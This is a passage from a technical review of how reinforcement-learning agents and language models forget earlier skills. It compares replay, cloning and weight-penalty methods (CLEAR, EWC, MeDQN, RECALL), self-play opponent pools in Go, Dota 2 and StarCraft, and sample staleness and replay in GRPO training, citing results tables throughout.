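The exact ratio of new to replayed data mattered little. With 75% new data, CLEAR eliminated most of the forgetting. Training on replayed data alone prevented forgetting very well, but the agent was slow to learn the task with keys. Even so, it kept improving on every task while collecting experience from a different one.

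New data matter more for a task that arrives late. Rolnick and colleagues inserted a fourth task at different points in the cycle to see whether a fuller buffer would slow the agent's learning. With the usual half-and-half mixture of new and replayed data, the agent learned the task equally well wherever it came. With replayed data only, it did markedly worse at later positions, because the task then made up a smaller share of the buffer.

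Rolnick and colleagues also varied the buffer size over a run of 900 million frames, using reservoir sampling. Buffers of 450 million and 50 million frames worked about equally well, with scores of 31.40 and 30.82 on the first task. With a buffer of 5 million, the agent scored 30.33 and forgot slightly. They suggest that the network may have overfitted to the few examples left. Once both buffers are full, the agent draws each frame in the 5 million buffer 90 times as often as each frame in the 450 million buffer. A first-in, first-out buffer of 5 million frames would have reached back less than 1% of the run, so the small buffer's success depended on keeping frames from the whole run.

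### When the old behavior is wrong

Cloning helps only if the recorded behavior is still worth reproducing. Rolnick and colleagues warn that if the actions available in a task changed during training, holding the agent to its old choices could damage its performance. They note that any method that prevents forgetting has this problem, and that such cases may require algorithms that forget selectively.

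A changed reward would cause similar trouble. In the earlier example, where an action's reward dropped from 1 to 0, a CLEAR agent's old records would still contain the reward of 1, a high probability for the action and a value estimate near 1. All three would push the agent toward the wrong action, and V-trace would not correct any of them.

Even in a fixed environment, records from early in training contain the choices of a barely trained network. Rolnick and colleagues argue that better policies account for more of the replayed experience as training goes on, so the penalty increasingly favors good behavior. They describe this as an intuition that needs further study. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues more generally that rehearsal protects only what the stored experience and signals preserve.

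### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does not replay any experience. When the agent finishes a task, EWC saves the network's weights θ* and estimates how important each one is to that task. During the next task, it adds a penalty to the loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)², summed over the weights i.

The importance F_i measures how strongly the probabilities of the agent's chosen actions depend on weight i. To estimate it, EWC samples steps from the old task, calculates the gradient of each chosen action's log-probability with respect to the weight, and averages the squared gradients. These averages form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. A larger λ protects the old task more strongly.

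In the two-weight model from earlier, the penalty only shifts error between the two states. The model has to output 1 on state a, whose features are (1, 1), and 0 on state b, whose features are (1, 0). With weights of (0.5, 0.5), it is right on a and wrong on b. The output on a depends equally on both weights, so each has an importance of 1. If the model now trains on b alone with λ = 1, the weights settle at (0.25, 0.5), which gives 0.75 on a and 0.25 on b. With λ = 9, they settle at (0.45, 0.5), which gives 0.95 on a and 0.45 on b. The two errors add up to 0.5 whatever the value of λ.

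EWC does not reach the weights (0, 1), which suit both states, because it penalizes changes to each weight separately, even when a rise in one cancels a fall in the other. Cloning penalizes changes in the *output* on a, so it would allow these offsetting changes, and training on b would then lead to exactly (0, 1). This is an advantage over EWC, although cloning needs some states from the old task to compare outputs on. The conflict may be milder in a deep network, which has far more spare weights.

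Plain EWC adds a separate penalty for every past task and has to store two numbers per weight for each. A variant called online EWC keeps one running total of importance,

F_total ← γ F_total + F_latest,

and only the most recent set of saved weights. Its memory use stays constant, and a γ below 1 gradually reduces the protection of older tasks.

Nolle and colleagues added online EWC to PPO in their parking experiment. PPO alone had a backward transfer of −0.904. With online EWC, it ranged from −0.820 to −0.764 across five combinations of λ and γ, so the agent still lost most of its earlier skills. Raising λ from 1 to 10 did not reduce forgetting, but it cut forward transfer from 0.062 to 0.031. The researchers suggest that a strong penalty constrains the network too much for it to learn new tasks easily.

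In their earlier version of the experiment, Nolle and colleagues also found that EWC reduced PPO's forgetting but did not stop it. They point out that reported successes against forgetting often come from fairly simple image-classification tests, and that studies covering both image classification and reinforcement learning tend to find weaker results in reinforcement learning.

### The Atari comparison

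Progress and Compress, which Jonathan Schwarz and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses two networks. One learns the new task, and the method then transfers what that network learned to a long-term network protected by online EWC.

Rolnick and colleagues compared CLEAR with Progress and Compress and with EWC on the same sequence of Atari games that Schwarz and colleagues had used, with the same network and settings. Using 75% new data, CLEAR did slightly better than Progress and Compress and much better than EWC, even though both of those methods require a signal when the task changes and CLEAR does not.

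The comparison used average reward over all of training, which also gives credit for fast relearning. An agent with no protection forgot a lot but recovered quickly when a game returned, and on some games it had a higher average than EWC. EWC's poor result may therefore be partly due to slow learning rather than forgetting.

### Value consolidation with a small buffer

Lan and colleagues apply the idea of penalizing changed outputs to forgetting within a single task. Their method, MeDQN (memory-efficient DQN), uses DQN's target network, a slightly older copy of the Q-network. It adds a consolidation loss to DQN's own:

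L = L_DQN + λ × the average over states s of Σ (Q(s, a) − Q_target(s, a))², summed over the actions a.

Computing the average requires states but no recorded rewards or outcomes. One version of MeDQN tracks the lowest and highest value seen for each state variable and generates random states within those limits. Space-sampled value decay also uses random states, but it makes the network forget their values, whereas MeDQN preserves them.

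This preserved the sine curve in the earlier regression example without storing any points from the first half. On four control tasks with short state descriptions, including Mountain Car, MeDQN with a buffer of 32 transitions outperformed DQN with a buffer of 10,000.

Random numbers rarely form a realistic image, however. On two of four simplified Atari games, MeDQN with invented states fell well behind a second version that takes real states from a moderately sized buffer. Lan and colleagues tested this second version on the simplified game Seaquest, with ten runs per setting:

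| Buffer size | DQN | MeDQN without consolidation | MeDQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.04 | 16.04 | 17.22 |
| 10,000 | 21.38 | 19.78 | 27.92 |
| 100,000 | 20.48 | 20.10 | 25.82 |

Consolidation raised the score by only 7% with a buffer of 1,000 transitions, but by 41% with 10,000 and 28% with 100,000. It therefore did more than compensate for a small buffer, but it could not fully replace stored transitions. On five full Atari games, MeDQN with a buffer of 100,000 transitions beat DQN with a million on three and matched it on two, while reducing the buffer's memory use from 7 GB to 0.7 GB.

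The strength of the penalty, λ, trades off stability against plasticity. In Mountain Car, agents with a small λ learned quickly at first but later became unstable, while agents with a large λ started slowly but finished better. Lan and colleagues therefore raise λ steadily during training, from 0.01 to 4 in that task.

MeDQN keeps the network close only to its recent behavior. Lan and colleagues replaced the target network every 100 to 1,000 steps in most tasks, and each new target includes any drift since the last replacement. Small losses could add up if the agent does not encounter a situation for a long time. They did not test sequences of different tasks, where this would matter most.

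### Unequal rewards and RECALL

An agent that keeps every past transition can avoid forgetting but still fail to learn new tasks. In the Continual World experiment described at the start, such an agent's success rate averaged only 0.19 when measured at the end of training on each task. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Replay-enhanced Continual Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause by training such agents on all 100 ordered pairs of ten robot-arm tasks. The final success rate averaged 0.87 on the first task but only 0.44 on the second. In 31 of the pairs, the agent never succeeded at the second task.

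They attribute this to the size of the rewards. An agent that has mastered a task earns large rewards on it, while its first attempts at a new task earn little. Suppose the old task's value targets average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and the new task's average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. An error of 10% of the average is then 100 on the old task and 0.1 on the new one. The squared error is a million times larger on the old task, so the old task dominates the updates.

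In one pair of tasks, the agent's success rate on the second task was 0 when the tasks shared a value network and at least 0.93 when each had its own. Giving each task its own policy network made almost no difference. These results support the explanation, though separate value networks also remove any other gradient interference between the tasks' values.

The RECALL method subtracts a running average from each task's targets and divides the result by a running standard deviation. In the example, both errors become 0.5. Whenever these statistics change, RECALL adjusts the last layer of the value network so that its predictions on the original scale stay the same.

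Like CLEAR, RECALL clones the old policy. CLEAR stores the probabilities the network gave when it collected each step, whereas RECALL records the finished policy's probabilities for all of a task's states once the task ends. Even states from poor early attempts are therefore paired with a skilled response. The disadvantage is that RECALL needs a signal for when each task ends.

Even with the complete record, the first task's success rate fell by more than 0.1 in 13 of the 100 pairs. An agent that keeps learning from old data without returning to the old task can overrate actions it never tried there, and it has no chance to find out that they fail. Cloning also addresses this problem.

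With RECALL, the average success rates on the pairs rose to 0.91 on the first task and 0.85 on the second. Zhang and colleagues then compared it with other methods, including PackNet and ClonEx, on a sequence of ten tasks and on the same ten tasks repeated. PackNet assigns part of the network to each task and freezes that part. ClonEx clones old policies from 10,000 stored samples per task. Like RECALL, ClonEx starts each new task from whichever old policy does best on it.

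| Method | Final success, 10 tasks | Final success, 20 tasks | Forgetting, 20 tasks | Forward transfer, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| EWC | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| PackNet | 0.87 | 0.79 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| ClonEx | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| All past data, no other changes | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −1.36 |
| RECALL | 0.89 | 0.90 | −0.04 | 0.42 |

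RECALL had the highest final success rate on both sequences, though its lead over PackNet and ClonEx on ten tasks is within the uncertainty of five runs. On the longer sequence, its buffer had room for 20 million transitions, 100 times the 200,000 samples that ClonEx stored. RECALL's success rate was 0.90, compared with 0.82 for ClonEx, but some of that gain may come from other differences between the methods.

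Zhang and colleagues tested RECALL's two parts, target normalization and cloning, separately and together. The combination worked best, and normalization alone helped more than cloning alone. Cloning alone improved results on some task sequences and worsened them on others, perhaps because it held back learning on new tasks that the network was already learning poorly.

### Which remedies work for fine-tuned agents

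Fine-tuning starts with a policy that someone else may have trained, and the original data may be missing. In the experiments described earlier, Wołczyk and colleagues compared four remedies. One was EWC, and another was episodic memory, which kept old transitions in the replay buffer. The other two penalized the KL divergence from the pre-trained policy. Behavioral cloning applied the penalty on states stored from before fine-tuning, while kickstarting applied it on the states the agent was currently visiting.

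Kickstarting produced the best NetHack score, over 10,000 points, and behavioral cloning came second. Agents with EWC got worse after some training. The pre-trained network was already reasonably good on the first level, so holding it to its original behavior there did no harm.

On the four-stage robot task, kickstarting failed completely. The pre-trained agent had never learned the first two stages, so the penalty held the network to meaningless outputs there. Behavioral cloning applied only to states from the last two stages, which left the agent free to learn the first two, and the agent completed all four stages in 80% of attempts. Episodic memory came next, then EWC, and all three did far better than ordinary fine-tuning. In Montezuma's Revenge, cloning again worked best, while EWC learned faster than ordinary fine-tuning but leveled off at a lower score.

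The choice of states also explains a weakness of kickstarting in NetHack. The agent rarely reached the Sokoban puzzles early in fine-tuning, so the penalty did little to preserve its skill at them. Behavioral cloning kept training the agent on the puzzles, using recorded games.

All of these remedies can do harm if the pre-trained policy is poor, because they stop the agent from improving on it. One way to limit this is to reduce the penalty during training. In NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues lowered the weight of the kickstarting penalty at every training step, so that it halved about every 35,000 steps.

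### Recent head-to-head tests

Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025), in *MEAL*, compared protective methods on a cooperative cooking game in which two agents prepare and deliver soup. Each task was a new kitchen layout. A score of 1 matches the best possible result for a single cook, so a good team can exceed it. Besides EWC and PackNet, the test included two methods that use stored experience: A-GEM, which alters updates that would conflict with old data, and ER-ACE, which applies different losses to new and replayed data. The first three columns of results are for the easiest kitchens:

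| Method | Final score | Forgetting | Forward transfer | Final score, hardest kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.05 | 0.70 | −0.32 | 0.01 |
| EWC | 1.00 | 0.02 | −0.58 | 0.62 |
| Online EWC | 1.61 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 1.13 |
| A-GEM | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| ER-ACE | 1.10 | 0.19 | −0.24 | 0.65 |
| PackNet | 1.75 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 1.29 |

EWC prevented forgetting far better here than in the parking experiment, and online EWC beat both methods that used stored data. But the agents had an advantage because they knew which kitchen they were in and had a separate output layer for each. When Tomilin and colleagues removed these separate layers, the scores of EWC and ER-ACE fell to about a third of their previous values. CLEAR was not in the comparison, so we can infer little about it from this result.

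After ten kitchens, plain EWC scored slightly higher than online EWC (1.60 versus 1.55), but after 100 it scored far lower (0.23 versus 1.45). Plain EWC adds a full penalty for each task, so after 100 tasks the network can hardly change. In online EWC, the total penalty levels off. If γ were 0.9 and a given weight were equally important to every task, its total importance would never exceed ten times its importance to one task. Most experiments on continual reinforcement learning use far fewer than 100 tasks and would not reveal this difference.

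*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) compared EWC with a replay method inspired by CLEAR, adding each to PPO. The simulated robot, HalfCheetah, lost a front or back leg and regained it every million steps.

| Method | Final reward | Normalized forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,078.8 | 0.242 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,036.6 | 0.242 |
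| PPO with replay | 504.9 | 0.173 |

EWC made no difference to forgetting on this robot, though it reduced forgetting somewhat on two other benchmarks. The replay agent forgot less but also learned much less, so its low forgetting is hard to interpret. Coursey and colleagues think that replaying old experience interfered with PPO's learning of the current task. On the two larger benchmarks, the replay method ran out of memory. These results are probably better evidence about adding replay to PPO than about CLEAR, which was built around a correction for experience collected under old policies.

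### Memory, task labels and new learning

| Method | What it stores | Needs to know when tasks change | Effect on learning new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | Past experience, with old probabilities and values | No | No slowdown in the probe test |
| EWC | Two numbers per weight for each task | Yes | Slows it, more so as tasks accumulate |
| Online EWC | Two numbers per weight in total | Yes | Slows it, but less than plain EWC |
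| MeDQN | A recent copy of the network and a small buffer | No | Slows early learning if the penalty starts out strong |
| RECALL | All past experience, with each finished policy's probabilities | Yes | Faster than learning from scratch |

Whether a penalty on weights uses less memory than a buffer depends on the size of the network and of each observation. For a network with a million weights stored at four bytes each, EWC's record of one task takes 8 MB. Lan and colleagues report that a million Atari images take 7 GB, so 8 MB would hold only about 1,100. If each observation is instead a dozen joint angles and positions, 8 MB would hold well over 100,000 observations, and a small cloning buffer may be the better use of the memory.

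The need for task labels is a more basic restriction. A parking robot could be told that the spaces are now diagonal, but an agent whose data shift because its own policy is improving has no task boundary at which to save its weights. CLEAR and MeDQN still work in that case. Alyahya and colleagues note that CLEAR's cloning can also be used with their own half-window, half-reservoir buffer, since the buffer determines which data the agent keeps and cloning affects how it trains on them.

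Researchers disagree about whether to protect the value function as well as the policy. CLEAR penalizes changes to both. Wołczyk and colleagues did not constrain the value network, following earlier results on robot tasks, while Tomilin and colleagues found that constraining it as well improved performance, most clearly with EWC. An old value estimate can become wrong as soon as the policy improves, even if the old actions are still good, so the better choice may depend on how close the agent was to its best performance when it stopped training on the task.

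## Replay windows in self-play and language-model training

In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing against copies of itself. The opponent is part of the environment, so the environment changes whenever the agent improves, even though the rules stay the same. Records of old games remain accurate, but they show how weaker versions of the agent played each position.

### AlphaGo Zero's window of 500,000 games

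*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves. At each position, the program searches through possible continuations and picks a move. It stores the position, the probability that the search gave to each move and, once the game ends, the winner. The program trains a neural network to predict these probabilities and the winner from the position alone, and the improved predictions make later searches stronger.

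Each training batch contains 2,048 positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. The best version so far plays 25,000 games per iteration, so the window spans 20 iterations. The table gives the figures for the two main runs, with the last two columns calculated as if games and updates came at a steady rate.

| Run | Games played | Updates | Window's share of all games | Age of the oldest data (updates) |
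|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4.9 million | 700,000 | 10% | 71,000 |
| 40 days | 29 million | 3.1 million | 1.7% | 53,000 |

If a game lasts about 150 moves, the network trained on each position only about twice in the first run and 1.5 times in the second.

Both stored targets become outdated because the search probabilities come from an older network and the winner depends on how that network played the rest of the game. AlphaGo Zero does not correct for either, so the replay window is its main limit on outdated data.

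Silver and colleagues report that learning progressed smoothly, without the oscillations or catastrophic forgetting that earlier research had suggested. Their evidence is a rating based on games between versions, which could hide the loss of a rarely used skill. Both runs used the same window, so comparing them does not show how much the window contributed. As another safeguard, a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best version before it could generate training data.

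### KataGo's growing window

KataGo, a later Go program, starts with a short window and lengthens it as data accumulate. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the window length as

N_window = c × (1 + β × ((N_total/c)^α − 1)/α),

where N_total is the number of positions recorded so far, c = 250,000, α = 0.75 and β = 0.4. After 64 million positions, N_total/c is 256, and 256^0.75 is 64. The window is therefore 250,000 × (1 + 0.4 × 63/0.75) = 8.65 million positions.

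The parameter β sets the initial growth rate. At first, the window gains four places for every ten new positions, so it drops six old ones. By 64 million positions, it gains one place and drops nine. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* gives a later version of the formula with α = 0.65, which makes the window grow more slowly:

| Positions recorded | Window, α = 0.75 | Share of all data | Window, α = 0.65 |
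|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 250,000 | 100% | 250,000 |
| 4 million | 1.18 million | 30% | 1.03 million |
| 64 million | 8.65 million | 14% | 5.75 million |
| 241 million | 23.2 million | 10% | 13.5 million |

The last row matches the length of KataGo's main run, for which Wu reports a final window of about 22 million. The network trained on each position about four times on average.

A growing window probably suits self-play because the program improves fastest at the start, so later games stay useful for longer than early ones. KataGo went from random moves to strong amateur play in less than a day, and its first games were soon of little use for training.

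Wu reports one informal test of window size. KataGo normally searches only a quarter of its moves thoroughly and records only those. Wu tried a version that searched every move thoroughly and recorded them all. With the usual window, this version overfitted badly for lack of data. A likely reason is that the same number of positions came from about a quarter as many games, and each game has only one winner to learn from. Wu doubled the window, but suspects it was still slightly too small.

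*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a similar problem in further training of an existing KataGo network. If the data store starts empty, the window is small and the network overfits, so the researchers first fill the store with the network's original training data. Their stated purpose is to prevent overfitting, but this presumably also helps the network retain its old skills.

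*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) presents a different approach to Go. Its program, QZero, learned through a form of Q-learning on stored self-play games. After five months of training on seven GPUs, it played at a level comparable to AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero.

### Losing to strategies the agent once beat

An agent that trains only against its latest version can go in circles. DeepMind (2019) illustrated this with rock-paper-scissors in a post quoted by Inverse. If the agent prefers rock, its next version learns paper, the one after that learns scissors, and then rock returns. Each version beats the one before it, but the agent makes no lasting progress.

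This cycle can occur without catastrophic forgetting. An agent that stored its values in a table would also go through it, because no single move beats all three. In more complex games, a player can often observe the opponent's strategy and respond to it, so one network could hold good responses to many strategies. But if current opponents stop using a strategy, the response to it disappears from the training data, and the network may forget that response.

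One solution is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against an equal mixture of all its past versions. Suppose 50% of them play rock, 30% play paper and 20% play scissors. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average, rock earns −0.1 and scissors −0.2. So the agent adds paper to the mixture, whatever the latest version plays. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium, at which neither player can gain by changing strategy.

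A record of past opponents' moves would be as useful as the opponents themselves in rock-paper-scissors, but not in longer games, where the record shows only how an opponent responded to the old agent's moves. A saved copy of the opponent can also respond to moves the agent has just learned. Games against saved opponents therefore give the agent on-policy data about old strategies, but playing them takes time.

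### Past opponents in OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team strategy game Dota 2 in 2019, trained against older versions of itself but used almost no old data. The latest version played itself in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20% (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The team trained the agent with PPO and aimed to use each piece of experience about once, before it was more than one version old. A new version came out every 32 gradient updates.

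Berner and colleagues tested both limits in small runs covering roughly the first week of training. Training on data about eight versions (256 updates) old slowed learning significantly. Using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from ever becoming competent. DQN also uses each transition eight times on average, and its oldest data are 250,000 updates old. OpenAI Five's batches were vastly larger, so the update counts are not directly comparable, but its on-policy method clearly tolerated much less reuse.

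Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues directly tested training against past opponents with AlphaStar, an agent that reached the top human league in the strategy game StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, they compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified version of AlphaStar's training. They measured forgetting by taking the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaging it over training.

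Agents that played only their latest version had an average minimum win rate of 46%, compared with 69% to 71% for the three methods that used past versions. But agents that played only past versions learned more slowly. Their final Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 1,143 when they chose past versions with equal probability and 1,273 when they favored the ones that beat them most often. Pure self-play agents reached 1,519. The best method split games equally between self-play and difficult past opponents. Its agents reached 1,540 and forgot no more than agents trained with the other two methods that used past versions.

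In the full training run, AlphaStar built up a league of almost 900 saved players. Some agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The researchers calculated which mixture of league players would be hardest to exploit. It consisted mostly of recent players, which suggests that the newest agents could still beat most older strategies.

AlphaStar kept old strategies available by playing against a league of past opponents, training on replayed experience with V-trace, and penalizing departures from a network trained to imitate human players. In one comparison, the penalty raised its rating from 1,020 to 1,400.

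### Why language models usually train on fresh samples

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action, and a complete response is called a rollout. For mathematics problems, the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, generates several responses to the same question. It gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO uses a clipping rule like PPO's as it makes the tokens in the correct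 responses more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. It then discards the group.

GRPO does not learn Q-values from individual steps, so it cannot reuse old data the way Q-learning does. Correcting a whole response with importance weights is also difficult, because small changes in token probabilities multiply. If an update makes every token in a 10,000-token response just 0.1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 22,000 times as likely. GRPO avoids such extreme weights by weighting and clipping each token separately, but this corrects only part of the mismatch between the old data and the current model.

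The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that using each response only once is simple and avoids this mismatch, but generating responses takes a lot of computation. Waiting for them to finish can waste even more computation. Slides for the training system *AReaL* describe a batch in which most responses take 10 minutes, but one takes two hours. If training has to wait for the whole batch, most of the processors stand idle for 110 minutes.

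### Limiting the age of samples

Asynchronous systems avoid this by generating and training at the same time, but they then have to train on responses that come partly or wholly from older versions of the model. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) sets a maximum age for these responses, measured in model versions. According to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AReaL enforces this limit by holding back new generation requests. When new weights arrive, the system interrupts unfinished responses and continues them with the new model, so one response can contain text from several versions.

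AReaL also changes the training objective. Ordinary PPO uses the policy that generated the data both to correct the gradients and as the reference point that limits the next update. AReaL uses a more recent policy as the reference point, so old data do not pull the model back toward an outdated version. Fu and colleagues report that AReaL trains up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems, with equal or better final performance.

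A response can age while the model is writing it or while it waits for training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) treats these separately. Its method, PACE, counts waiting time in full but discounts generation time according to how much the model has changed on the text written so far. It then discards the responses with the highest effective age. On mathematics problems, this improved results over unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of the speed gain.

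Comparing fresh and old responses directly can be misleading. In *DORA* (2026), responses from the current model were correct 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for those one version old. But long responses are more likely to be unfinished when the model changes, and harder problems tend to need longer responses. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap was less than 0.6 percentage points. This shows that responses one version old are about as accurate as fresh ones, but not that they are equally good to train on.

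Tests with greater mismatch show clear harm. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) varied the number of updates per batch of responses from 4 to 16 when training an 8-billion-parameter model. As this number rose, average accuracy after 1,600 updates fell for all three algorithms. The paper's correction method improved accuracy at every setting but did not remove the decline.

Older data often makes training unstable rather than slow. *BAPO* (2025) found that it made GRPO less stable and the model's responses less varied, which reduces exploration. In one setting in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), runs with different random seeds had nearly identical learning curves and all collapsed at the same batch, so the collapse was evidently not due to chance alone.

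Old responses can still contain useful information, but *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that clipping causes much of the difficulty in learning from them. GRPO normally stops reinforcing a change once a token's importance weight leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. With old data, many tokens are outside that range, so the model learns little from them. Widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored fast early learning. The paper traces the collapses to a narrow group of updates, and says they start when training lowers the probability of tokens from poor responses that are already unlikely under the current model.

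This suggests that a single age limit is crude. *Stale but Stable* (2026) instead tightens the clipping range for older samples, which improved performance when much of the data was old. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) changes the objective so that its importance weights do not depend on the current model. Training then stayed largely stable with 24 updates per batch. This result is for diffusion models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right.

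### Replay buffers for language models

Some recent methods deliberately reuse responses after their first update. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) describes the one closest to a standard replay window. In each batch of B responses, a fraction δ are new and the rest come from a first-in, first-out buffer with capacity C. The method uses importance weights to correct for the fact that an older version of the model generated the buffered responses.

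Each response is used 1/δ times on average and stays in the buffer for C/(δB) steps. With invented values of B = 256, δ = 0.5 and C = 512, the model would train on each response twice on average, and the buffer would discard it after four steps. Generation would take half as much compute as with entirely new batches.

How much old data can be reused without hurting results seems to depend on the task. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) keeps the most recent responses to each question and combines them with new ones to make groups of eight. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, even groups with one new response and seven old ones gave results comparable to the best settings without replay.

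In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) warn that simple replay can destabilize training because language models change quickly with each update. Their buffer discards responses above a certain age and favors those with large positive or negative advantages. It adds old responses to a full batch of new ones without replacing any of the new ones. The method outperformed both GRPO and simple replay in tests with three sizes of Qwen3 on five mathematics benchmarks.

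Other methods also look beyond age when choosing what to keep:

- *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each stored episode a priority that decays with age, and removes the one with the lowest priority when the buffer is full.
- *ExGRPO* (2025) stores responses to questions that the model sometimes gets right and groups them by success rate.
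- *RLEP* (2025) first trains a model until it stops improving, then restarts from the beginning and mixes the first run's successful responses with new ones. This speeds up learning, but only after the cost of the first run.

These buffers are mainly meant to save computation. *ReFlow* (2026), for example, uses stored responses to continue training when too few new ones are ready. It also found that replay can reduce gradient noise, though it notes the risk of bias. A buffer that covers only a few recent updates on mathematics problems can do little to preserve a model's other abilities, because it contains no examples of them.

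### Forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Even without such examples, language models often keep their earlier abilities well under reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* found much less forgetting than with supervised fine-tuning. Its language-model experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO without any penalty for departing from the original model.

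In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or combining numbers to reach a target. They then measured the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct responses from a larger model. The table shows the gain on the new task, followed by the drop on the others, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

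| Model and method | Instructions | General knowledge | Number puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced larger gains in instruction following, which may explain some of its extra forgetting there. That cannot explain the result on the number puzzles, where GRPO produced much larger gains and no measurable forgetting.

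Both papers attribute the difference to on-policy data. *RL's Razor* tested this by comparing four methods on the chemistry task. The two that trained on the model's own current responses forgot less than the two that used outside responses, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers. Chen and colleagues found that removing GRPO's penalty for departing from the original model usually had little effect on forgetting. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler on-policy algorithm, also forgot little in most cases, though Llama's average score on other tasks fell by 7.7 points when it learned to follow instructions. These results count against Song Lai and colleagues' view that GRPO limits forgetting through the way it calculates advantages.

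On-policy training may help because it favors solutions the model already produces often. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 20% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Keeping only its correct responses gives 75% A and 25% B, and the KL divergence of this new policy from the old one is log(1/0.8), or 0.22. If a supervised dataset contains only answer B, the model has to move to 100% B, and the divergence is log(1/0.2), or 1.61. Both new policies are always correct, but the second requires a much larger change. *RL's Razor* proves that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest such divergence.

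The paper measured how well the divergence on the new task, this time averaged over the original model's outputs, predicts forgetting. In a small image-classification experiment, the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. For the language models, it accounted for 71%. In the image experiment, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels required the smallest change in the model's outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so low forgetting did not depend on using reinforcement learning.

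Chen and colleagues found that this relationship did not always hold in their experiments, and one of their results is hard to explain by divergence alone. They fine-tuned models on correct responses that the original model had written, which should require little change, yet the models still forgot a lot. Generating new responses at the start of each pass through the data mostly solved the problem. A fixed set of responses may push the model too far toward those particular texts, whereas new ones reflect the model's current behavior. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the models then learned less.

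### Why agents trained from scratch forget faster

PPO also trains on its own current data, yet it lost nearly all its earlier parking skills, most likely because its policy had to change much more than a language model's. A language model that already solves some of the new problems can improve by making its better responses more likely. A small network that has only learned perpendicular parking has to discover new maneuvers, and hundreds of thousands of steps can change its policy greatly. PPO's clipping limits each update relative to the latest policy, so many small changes can still add up.

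The structure of the policy may also matter. Chen and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised training in a simple simulation, where the old and new tasks were two separate peaks in a probability distribution. When the model was a single bell curve, it had to move away from the old peak to reach the new one, and reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised training (0.70 against 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1). When the model had two bell curves, reinforcement learning moved one and left the other almost unchanged, while supervised training caused a loss of 0.12. A pre-trained language model is probably more like the model with two curves, because it can respond to different prompts in very different ways, while a small control network may be closer to the single curve.

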